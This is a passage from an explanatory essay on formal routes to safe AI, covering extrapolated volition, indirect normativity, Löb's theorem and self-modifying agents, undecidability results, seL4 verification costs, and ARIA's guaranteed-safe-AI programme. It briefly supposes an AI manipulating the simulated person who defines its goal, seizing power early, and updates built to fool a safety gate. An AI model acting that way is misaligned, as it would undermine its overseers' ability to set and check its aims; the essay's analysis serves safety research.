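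5. It looks for wishes that agree, and weighs their strength and clarity as well as their number. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%.
6. It acts where agreement is strong, and leaves options open where people's future decisions are unpredictable.

The AI would also keep track of how reliable its estimate was. Yudkowsky used "spread" for unpredictability, "muddle" for self-contradiction and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person concerned. All three should weaken a reason to act more than a reason to hold back. For example, a prediction that people's incomprehensible future selves will probably adore cheesecake is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake today, but a decent reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes. When spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should call a programmer or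 shut down.

Yudkowsky meant extrapolated volition only as a starting point. The AI would use it to work out what people would want instead, which might be a different procedure or no AI at all. Two days after first writing the essay, he decided that his rules about agreement should not bind this first procedure, because they could make it too hard to replace. He added that he might abandon the whole idea in 2005.

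He left three large questions open. The first is whose wishes count. His answer was everyone now alive, with later rounds deciding whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. This includes infants, whose minds contain no plan to become adults. An AI that extrapolated an infant's mind strictly on the infant's own terms might produce something no parent would recognize. This was one reason he proposed combining everyone's volitions instead of giving each person their own wish. Another was that a collective procedure can later hand power to individuals, but separate individual wishes could never be used to rewrite the rules that divide people from one another.

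The second gap is extrapolation. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI takes what it knows about Fred and does "something complicated". He joked that the same name could apply to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets its waving leaves. He also noted that a model detailed enough to predict a person's mature opinions might itself be a person, with its own interests. Forbidding such models could bias the result or prevent the AI from getting one. He hoped that statistical predictions would be enough, such as 99% confidence that 78% to 82% of people would agree on something.

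The third question is what happens when wishes conflict. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80% of people would turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and would vote to exclude the other 20% or to allow the torture of newly created minds. He would not rule this out with a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. But a judge from 1800 might well have vetoed the America of 2000, including interracial marriage, so a judge's horror would not show whether the outcome was a catastrophe or moral progress.

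### Hibbard's critiques

Hibbard criticized the Institute's goals both before and after it proposed extrapolated volition. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he complained that its earlier guidelines depended on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. He argued that to apply the guidelines' definition of friendliness, an AI would have to know most humans well enough to separate what their minds share from what is individual, and only a superintelligence could do that. Until the AI became superintelligent, its programmers would choose the values that guided its learning. He expected those programmers to work for corporations or governments, which would choose profit or power, so he wanted regulation.

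In 2005 Hibbard granted that the new theory no longer relied on undefined terms, though "knew more" and "thought faster" are still far from being mathematically defined. He repeated his objection about the AI's development. By his account, the Institute held that a non-sentient optimization process needs no values of that kind. He answered that human brains and evolution both depend heavily on reinforcement, and that intelligence without it might be too inefficient to build. His objection does not depend on this claim about reinforcement, because an AI must already be very capable before it can predict what humanity would want, and its makers need some reason to trust what it does in the meantime.

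Hibbard also doubted that the extrapolation would produce one answer. A prediction covers a range of possible futures, and there may be no single volition that fits them all. Yudkowsky planned for the AI to fail visibly and harmlessly in that case. Hibbard pointed out that a harmless failure would not stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by another method, and the essay does not solve this problem.

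Two of Hibbard's other criticisms are weaker. He said the theory assumed a "final" state of human history, but Yudkowsky had proposed an initial procedure that could replace itself. Hibbard also argued that the theory was confused about extrapolation, which all intelligent systems do, and that without this confusion it was close to his own proposal to maximize long-term happiness. But predicting what will make people happy is different from predicting what they would choose after thinking about it. For example, a person might, on reflection, refuse a drug that would guarantee lifelong happiness.

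### A goal defined by one person's thinking

"Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for defining a goal by a process for finding out what is good, instead of defining what is good directly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* writes such a goal as a function U(*w*), the score a person would give the world *w* after thinking it over in ideal conditions. This definition is not fully mathematical, because "thinking it over in ideal conditions" is still expressed in English.

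In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to specify a goal formally rather than in English. He claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal to be "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without further restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster. He did not think he had adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

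The definition starts with recorded data about one person's brain, so whoever chooses the person greatly influences the result. Any recording is also finite and imperfect. It might cover some hours of ordinary life, but the definition uses it to determine what this person would conclude after a very long time in circumstances nobody has experienced.

The next step uses the data to define a program that behaves as the brain did. Infinitely many programs reproduce any finite recording, so the definition also needs a rule for choosing among them. A standard rule gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. Nobody has to find or run the chosen program, because the rule identifies it just as "the smallest prime above a trillion" identifies a number. This makes the step easier than building an emulation, but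 it also means nobody can inspect the program. The shortest program that fits may describe quirks of the recording equipment, or match the recorded hours and then behave unlike any person.

If engineers built a simplified model of the brain instead, each simplification would be an ethical decision. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) uses hunger as an example. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But empathy seems to depend partly on the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, so there is also a reason to keep it.

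The definition then places the modelled person in a simulated environment, with powerful computers and up to several centuries to think. The person might go mad or become attached to a bad idea with nobody to object. The builders must also decide how long the simulation lasts and what it contains. The objection in the post is that this replaces the question of right and wrong, which people have considered for thousands of years, with the question of how long to run a simulation, about which nobody has useful intuitions. The person's views might settle, so that the exact length would not matter, but whether they settle might also depend on the environment.

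Finally, the person returns a utility function, and the AI maximizes it. The post compares this goal to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. That number is exactly defined, but nobody could count the primes, since the limit has more than 10²⁹ digits. The AI would similarly have to estimate its utility function, and it may be able to take power before it can reason well about such an abstract definition. A small error could also matter a great deal, because the best world under a nearly correct utility function can be very different from the best world under the correct one.

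Even with perfect estimates, the imagined person may return a bad function. They still have to solve the problems of missing values and changing physics, though with far more time than any programmer. The AI might also have a motive to influence them, since it would benefit from a function that is easy to satisfy. It could do so only if the calculation takes account of it, for example if the person studies how such an AI would behave.

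### Putting many brains into the goal

One way to reduce the influence of a single person is to include everyone. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a later project, MetaEthical.AI, starts from mathematical models of the world and of the adult human brains in it. It derives a "rational utility function" from each brain, then combines these functions using a social welfare function, which turns many people's utilities into one ranking.

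The rule makes a large difference. Suppose a policy gives 80 people one point each and takes three points each from 20 others. It passes if the rule is to add up the points, since the total is plus 20, but fails if the rule is to consider only the worst-off person. This is Yudkowsky's problem of the 80% and the 20% again, but now the designers must settle it in advance.

MetaEthical.AI defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its own decision process would reach if it made better decisions and avoided "unrelated distortions of value". A reader of the *New MetaEthical.AI Summary* asked how anyone could measure such a distortion. The reply was that people also make higher-order decisions, about what to value and how to decide, and that the method follows the changes those decisions would produce. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart*,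 a commenter preferred Christiano's version because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. The commenter also worried that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games around them, and that some people may want to keep further reflection from changing their views. An AI that respected this wish would preserve the views those games had shaped.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also leans toward including many people. It prefers extrapolated volition to Christiano's design because extrapolated volition is more democratic and allows for moral improvement. Its author would rather avoid mathematical optimization altogether. Doing so would mean giving up the kind of goal the Institute hoped to prove things about.

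The more exact goals all contain a model of at least one human mind. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, argue that this is unavoidable. They argue that an AI's utility function must model human ethical intuitions, in all their variety, to avoid violating them, and they expect the most accurate models to come from the scientific study of people and their brains. Blake, Stahl and Fairweather, in *Robot Ethics*, go further and recommend giving the AI itself a nature like ours, because they expect an alien mind to discard any sympathy for humans that engineers put in it. That conclusion is doubtful if sympathy is the goal by which the AI judges every change to itself, as the Institute intended.

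The choice between a specification and a brain is therefore less clear-cut than it seemed in the 2009 exchange. A specified AI could still have machinery that its designers understand, and it might never run the brain model that defines its goal. But the claimed advantage of a specification was that the designers would know what the machine was trying to do. With Christiano's goal, they would know that it was trying to do whatever a certain person would decide after centuries of thought, but they could not look up what that person would decide.

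## Proving that the goal survives self-modification

By 2013 Yudkowsky had found a serious difficulty with keeping a goal fixed through self-modification, which he had once expected to be the easy part. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to describe an AI that would approve building very similar AIs with similar goals, which would approve others in turn, like repeating tiles on a floor, but the most straightforward way to formalize this fails.

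Suppose an AI takes an action only once it has proved that the action serves its goal. Before building a successor that follows the same rule, it has to prove that the successor's actions will also serve that goal. It can't do this in the obvious way, even if the successor is an exact copy of itself.

### Löb's theorem

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Let T be a theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. T can express statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and logicians can code each string as a number. The notation □P means "T proves P".

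It would be convenient if T proved □P → P for every statement P, meaning that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that this is almost never possible:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for statements it already proves. For example, if T could prove that any proof of "0 = 1" would be correct, T would prove "0 = 1" and be worthless. This special case is Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

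The proof resembles a playground trick with the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then P". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the rules about □ that the argument requires, which amount to saying that T can follow its own reasoning. The steps are:

1. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S. Since S states that P holds in that case, T proves P. T can carry out this argument itself, so T proves □S → □P.
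2. By assumption T proves □P → P, so T proves □S → P.
3. That is exactly what S states, so T proves S.
4. T can verify the proof it has just found, so T proves □S. By step 2, T proves P.

### Why an agent can't approve its equal

Suppose an AI, the parent, has the goal G and takes an action *b* only if the theory T proves *b* → G ("if I do *b*, then G"). The parent is considering a successor that uses the same theory and rule but finds proofs faster.

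The parent can't check each of the successor's future actions, because if it could, it would hardly need the successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the requirement known as the Vingean principle, which says that the parent's trust must rest on general facts about how the successor decides, without predicting what it will decide.

The parent knows that the successor will do *b* only if T proves *b* → G. To conclude that G will follow, the parent needs to prove □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G) for every action *b* open to the successor. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this for a given action only if T already proves that the action leads to G. If it could prove this for every action, including "erase the goal", then T would prove that erasing the goal achieves the goal, and the parent could approve any action.

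This argument doesn't depend on the successor being more intelligent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by the mathematician Nik Weaver, notes that the agent can't even affirm that its reasoning before the modification is sound. Limited memory and speed don't remove the problem, since a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with bounded resources.

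### A chain of theories that runs out

Löb's theorem does allow a stronger theory to prove that a weaker one is reliable. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ adds to T₀, for every statement P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂.

A parent that reasons in T₃ can now approve a successor that reasons in T₂, because T₃ contains the axioms that justify relying on T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can in turn approve one that uses T₀. After three rewrites the process stops, because T₀ contains no axiom that justifies relying on any theory as strong as itself. An AI that expected to rewrite itself a million times could start from T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but each rewrite, though meant as an improvement, would leave it reasoning from weaker axioms.

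The loss would change what the AI is willing to do. Suppose its goal is that a certain alarm never sounds, and somebody has wired the alarm to a computer that searches through all proofs in T₀ and sounds the alarm if it finds a proof of "0 = 1". An AI using T₁ can prove that it may leave the computer running, but an AI using T₀ can't, so it has to disconnect the computer even though there is no danger.

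Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to stop this decline. In Weaver's description, each is an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can prove that activating the next one is justified, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. But the agents must find a proof before they act, and although a computer can check any given proof, there is no limit on how long it may take to find one.

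Weaver suggested letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean letting it rewrite only some of its code. It could freely improve the part that searches for proofs, while a fixed part decided whether each action was justified. This is sensible engineering, similar to the simple proof checkers that chip designers use. But the deciding part never improves, and the machine can't hand over control to a successor that has a different deciding part.

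In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard objected to the whole approach. An agent that proves things about its environment has to assume probabilities for what it will observe and for whether its memory is reliable. Because these assumptions are arbitrary, he argued, its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than another agent's statistical calculations. He is right about the environment. The Institute hoped for a proof about the AI's aims, which needs fewer such assumptions. But the parent in this example has to prove that G will come about, and G will usually be a fact about the world.

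### Probabilities in place of proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which concerns proof, doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99.9% sure of its own reliability might therefore be able to trust a successor that an agent demanding certainty could not trust.

Proving that the goal survives self-modification requires a system that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced such a system, by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI called it a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no theory of this kind can define truth for its own statements, since such a definition would produce a sentence that is true exactly when it is false.

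The system can avoid a contradiction if it knows its own probabilities only approximately. If it gives a statement a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it is certain that the probability lies between *a* and *b*, but it never knows the exact figure. Consider the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 1". If the probability were below 1, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain of the sentence, so the probability would be 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1. The system can be sure that the figure is above 0.999, or above 0.999999, but it is also certain, wrongly, that the figure is below 1. It needs this small error about itself to avoid the contradiction.

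The proof establishes that such an assignment of probabilities exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. Demski and colleagues describe the system as not computationally feasible. The result shows that this kind of self-trust isn't contradictory, but nobody could build an AI on it.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed in 2016, is closer to something a computer could run. It deals with uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. For example, before working it out, a person might reasonably give a 10% probability that the 3,000th digit of pi is a 3. Under ordinary probability theory, a rational agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, so it can't be uncertain about the digit. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can win money from anyone who hasn't, but that doesn't make the loser irrational. So the usual argument for the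 theory's rules, that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, doesn't show that a rational agent must know the digit.

Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore set a weaker requirement. As Demski and colleagues summarize it, the beliefs only have to be hard to exploit, where "hard" depends on how complicated the betting strategy is and how much computation it needs. A logical inductor treats its probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited money from it. It also gradually learns to make sensible predictions about its own beliefs.

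A computer can run a logical inductor, but each round takes a finite but wildly impractical amount of time. The guarantees apply only in the long run, and early on its beliefs "can be almost anything". An AI about to rewrite itself would need to know whether its beliefs about that rewrite were already good. A June 2018 LessWrong post was titled *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*, and in 2025 Demski and colleagues could still only conjecture which extra conditions would make a good tiling theorem possible.

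Other researchers have changed the logic instead. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two that remain consistent. Any such logic must weaken at least one of the rules in Löb's proof or restrict self-reference, so it describes an agent that can't always follow its own reasoning as T can.

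### The 2025 result

*Understanding Trust* is the most direct recent advance. In it, Demski and colleagues drop the requirement that an agent prove its actions are good. They study agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility, and ask when such an agent would have no incentive to change itself.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. Agents with more standard decision theories often have a reason to rewrite themselves, for instance to make a threat credible. An updateless agent already acts as if it had made the useful commitments.

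A simple version of the theory, which picks one action at a time, can still go wrong. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and somebody erases its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other press will be red with probability *r*, it values pressing red at 5*r* dollars and pressing green at 10(1 − *r*) dollars. When *r* is above two thirds, it presses red, even though it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

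This problem disappears if the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. A theorem shows that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself. But the theorem's assumption violates the Vingean principle, because the agent decides everything in advance and never has to trust a later decision.

Demski and colleagues then proved a theorem for the version that chooses one action at a time, under five assumptions. The agent must not be rewarded or punished for how it thinks. Each rewrite must change only one response to one situation, and must not cause another rewrite. The agent's decisions must not conflict as they do with the buttons. The agent must know its own decision rule. Finally, before it finds its best future action, it must rate that action at least as highly as it would after finding it. Demski and colleagues compare this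 to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

Given all this, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The theorem respects the Vingean principle, which is real progress, but it is far from proving that a goal will last. It covers changing one response, which is much less than writing a new program. It also concerns motives and doesn't address blunders, which were a large part of the Institute's worry. Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and expect even the improved versions they hope for to be "woefully unrealistic". *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned online note, claims to replace the chess assumption with an error that shrinks on average as the agent learns, but it still needs other strong assumptions.

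A less ambitious approach gives up certainty and limits the total risk instead. A Gödel machine, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that improves itself, makes a change only after proving that the change raises its expected utility. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces each proof with a statistical test and limits the total chance of error over the machine's lifetime. For example, it might allow a 0.5% chance of error on the first update, 0.25% on the second and half as much each time after that, so that the total never exceeds 1%. By the 20th update, the allowed chance of error would be about one in 100 million. This limits how much small risks can add up over many rewrites, but it works only if the tests are valid, and it protects only the score they measure.

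Most self-modifying systems that people run do without such proofs. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes programs that repeatedly edit their own code and improve on benchmarks without having to prove anything. An emulated person who edited their own mind would be in a similar position. Löb's theorem would not stop them, because people don't demand a proof before they trust their future judgement. But they would have only ordinary confidence in each change, which may not be enough if they make a million changes.

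### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics think such a proof is impossible for a more general reason. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have a particular behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program is safe. For any program M, a second program can run M in isolation and launch a missile if M ever finishes. This second program is safe exactly when M runs forever. A general test for safety would therefore also determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

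Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude from this that engineers should build the guarantee into an AI's architecture instead of trying to check an arbitrary AI afterwards. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is much more pessimistic. The word "unverifiability" comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who used it in 2017 for the broad, informal claim that nobody can fully verify proofs, software or the behaviour of intelligent agents. Gumbau Mezquita gives it a formal meaning and uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine, for every safe system, whether it will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. He infers that only systems that have stopped changing what they do, and are therefore no longer general,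 can have a lasting safety certificate.

The standard reply is that a designer needs only one program that can be proved safe, not a method that works for all programs. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his example of chips that multiply, and the reply is correct about Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita himself accepts that somebody may verify one fixed system at one moment.

Gumbau Mezquita's claim about lasting certificates is open to the same reply. A program could freely rewrite most of its code but send every output through a filter that it can't alter and that blocks the number 7. Its behaviour could keep changing forever, and a short proof would still show that it will never print a 7. He treats this kind of containment as a sacrifice of generality. It may be one, but a machine that can do everything except print a 7 is not narrow in any ordinary sense. But nobody knows how to write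 a filter for friendliness.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no automatic gate can accept every update that improves an AI and reject every update that doesn't. An update could contain a copy of the gate, run that copy on itself, and then behave well if the gate rejects it and badly if the gate accepts it, so either decision would be wrong. A gate that uses randomness and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible.

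But a gate that rejects this update misses an improvement without letting anything dangerous through. A gate that requires a proof can avoid every bad update if its axioms are true and the designer accepts that it will also reject many good ones. Gates that rely on limited testing can accept bad updates. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each one raises the tested score and lowers the true score.

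The reply that the designer needs only one program helps less against Löb's theorem, because that program has to judge its own successors and can't straightforwardly approve any that reason as it does. The designer still has to choose one of the ways around this obstacle and accept its assumptions.

### Whether the reply also answers Legg

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published a stronger kind of limit in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

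His first main result is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*. For any predictor, someone can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor is wrong about the resulting sequence every time. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence.

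Legg's second result is that, for any consistent formal system able to express the question, there is a number *m* such that, for every *n* above *m*, the system can't prove of any predictor that it learns all sequences of complexity up to *n*, even though such predictors exist. Suppose there were such a proof when *n* is a million. A short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then output the predictor. That program needs only a few dozen bits beyond its fixed part to specify *n*, but its output would have a complexity of about a million bits, which is a contradiction. Legg estimated that *m* would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system.

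The theorem rules out proofs of only one claim about a predictor's power. Other claims about the predictor may still be provable, however complex it is, so people overstate the theorem when they summarize it, as they sometimes do, as a proof that nobody can analyse complex programs.

Rice's theorem allows proofs about individual programs, but Legg's theorem covers every sufficiently powerful predictor, so choosing a convenient program doesn't avoid it. Legg extended the theorem to AIs that learn from reward, since they have to predict which actions will bring reward. He concluded that at some point the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental.

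However, the theorem concerns predictors with an extraordinary kind of power. Legg also proved that one simple predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the *n*th digit. Sequences that need a complex predictor take longer to generate, and by the 300th digit 2ⁿ is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is hard to see why a superintelligence would need to predict such sequences. The simple predictor is also far too slow to use, so a theory of prediction for real computers would have to limit the predictor's running time as well. Legg thought this might be the only reasonable way forward but would be much harder to analyse.

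His theorem doesn't mention safety, but in the same year Legg sketched a separate argument that nobody could prove an AI friendly. According to a 2016 post on the blog Nintil, the sketch "wasn't solid". A commenter there took its main idea to be that proving an AI both powerful and safe would include proving it powerful, which is impossible. The commenter suggested proving only that *if* the AI is powerful, it is safe. This works. For example, the proof that the filter blocks the number 7 is the same whether the program behind it is brilliant or useless.

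The answer is less complete if an AI has to predict correctly in order to be good. An AI that pursues extrapolated volition has to predict what people would want if they knew more. A designer might prove that the AI aims at the correct answer without proving that it will find it. Proving that it will would require proving something about its ability to predict. Legg's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because human wishes are a much smaller subject than all sequences up to a given complexity.

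## How far formal guarantees have got

In 2014, MIRI published a mathematical research agenda that it came to call agent foundations. The agenda listed open problems, including how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and how it could trust a successor despite Löb's theorem. Logical induction, from 2016, is probably the best-known result. The work made some confused questions precise, but it did not produce a design that engineers could build.

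In early 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a second programme, which it described as relying far more on hands-on programming. The programme aimed to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without depending on gradient descent, the method used to train today's language models by adjusting a network's numbers in many small steps. MIRI did this work in private, so outsiders can't judge how close it came to that aim. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "at this point, largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, and Soares was unsure why it had failed.

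MIRI continued its work on agent foundations, and the statement was not a verdict on that work. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, a summary on LessWrong, named two theoretical projects as the most interesting research MIRI had written up publicly that year. The statement is still bad news for the specification route, because the programme that failed was the one meant to lead to something people could build.

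MIRI turned from technical research toward policy and public warning in 2023 and 2024. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would cause human extinction, and call for an international halt. One small organisation's failure is weak evidence that the task is impossible, but better evidence that it is hard, since few people had worked on it longer or wanted more to succeed.

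The big AI companies have hardly tried. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Only two were about safety by design, the category that includes formal proofs of how a system will behave, while 31 were about making better use of human feedback. (The count leaves out unpublished work.)

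### What a proof costs

The best figures on how much work a proof takes come from ordinary software. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls what other programs can do with the computer's memory and devices. In 2009 its makers finished a proof that its source code does what its specification describes. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that produced it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code it covered. Design, documentation, code and proof together took about 25 person-years.

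The proof accounted for about 20 of those years, nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The specification took only about four person-months because the designers already knew what a kernel is for. For a friendly AI, the specification might well take more work than the proof.

The work also supports the Institute's low opinion of testing. Early use of the kernel had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before verification began, and verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

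The work needed to re-prove a program after changing it matters even more for an AI that rewrites itself. The seL4 team wrote one small, self-contained feature in a day and proved it in less than a week. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code, but redoing the proofs took about a person-year because the change broke assumptions that the proofs of many other parts relied on. An AI that rewrote its own central reasoning would probably be making changes of the second kind, though it might also prove things much faster than people do.

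By 2026 the seL4 proofs had grown to nearly a million lines, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. They now cover the protection of data between programs and, on two types of processor, the translation from C into machine code. The group is still working on a version for several processor cores and on leaks through timing. Heiser (2026), who worked on the original proof and so is hardly neutral, calls the breadth and depth of the verification "still unrivalled". If he is right, the most thoroughly verified kernel seventeen years after that proof is still one that started at under 10,000 lines.

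Proved software has also survived real attacks. Between 2012 and 2017, the HACMS programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, built verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. Unproved code is more vulnerable. The seL4 Foundation's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel* announces version 17.0.0, with security-relevant fixes to unverified versions of the kernel and to code that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported a number of the problems.

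### Proofs about neural networks

People have proved much less about trained networks. In 2017 researchers verified some properties of small networks, with 300 artificial neurons each, meant to help drones avoid collisions. One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers could state this safety property exactly because it involves only a few numbers, such as distances, angles and speeds.

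By 2022 an annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers. For a network like this, the tools usually try to prove that its answer stays the same if no pixel in a given picture changes by more than a small amount. Each proof covers only one picture and doesn't show that the answer is right. If the network labels a picture of a cat as a dog, a tool may prove that it will give slightly altered versions of that picture the same label.

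The largest language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters, but size is only part of the difficulty. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmless answer that a tool could check, and nobody has published a proof that such a model is safe in any general sense.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 David Dalrymple, a programme director based in Britain, and a large group of co-authors proposed a new form of the formal approach, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". The Institute had wanted to know what an AI was aiming at, but under this approach the AI could be a trained network that nobody understands, provided that something else checks what it does.

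The approach has three parts. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The second is a specification of which effects are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct.

Suppose an AI plans the output of a country's power stations. The world model describes the grid, the demand for electricity and the weather, with probabilities for whatever is uncertain. For the specification, Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The rule might be

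P(blackout if the AI's plan goes ahead) − P(blackout if nobody acts) ≤ 0.000001.

The comparison is needed because no planner can guarantee that a storm won't cut the power. The verifier rejects any plan without a valid proof of this inequality.

If a network controls the equipment from moment to moment, a direct proof may be too hard to find. Ammann's alternative is a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies the property. For example, a function *V* might give every state of the grid a score. Every state with a blackout scores above 1, the grid starts below 1, and nothing the controller does can raise the score. Then the controller can't cause a blackout in the model. Writing *V* by hand may be hopeless, but engineers can train a second network to find it. Checking that *V* meets these conditions is far easier than finding it, and engineers only need to trust the checker.

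The year before, Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed a more sweeping plan based on proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification. AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them as proof-carrying code, and every powerful computer chip would run only such code. They expected that the finished programs would generally not be neural networks, because the insides of a language model look too messy to verify. The plan is close to the Institute's original one, except that AI would do the work. It depends on finding a way to turn what a language model has learned into ordinary code, and nobody has shown that this is possible for more than small pieces of what a model has learned.

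Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep writing the specifications, with AI helping to make sure nothing is missing. They put off requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with easier ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Whether that holds depends on how the computer works, which its designers know. But they also want machines that synthesise DNA to refuse any job without a proof of safety. Such a proof would have to cover how human bodies would react to what the DNA makes, and biologists have no model complete enough for that.

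### ARIA changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, committed £59 million to this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple was the first to direct. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI does. By April 2025, nine research teams were working on practical applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

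In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the programme's machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had wanted to pay for would probably arrive anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs instead.

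ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, such as energy networks, and moved its applied work to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in the revised plan of May 2026: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that use AI to prove software and hardware secure.

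These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of controlling it, not a failure of the mathematics. But the purpose of the proofs has changed a great deal. The 2024 plan would have required a guarantee before anyone used powerful AI at all, whereas in the 2026 plan AI helps to strengthen systems that hostile people or machines might attack. One goal of the new projects is to contain AI agents, which is closer to the original purpose, but stronger containment doesn't improve the agents' aims.

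### What the proof takes for granted

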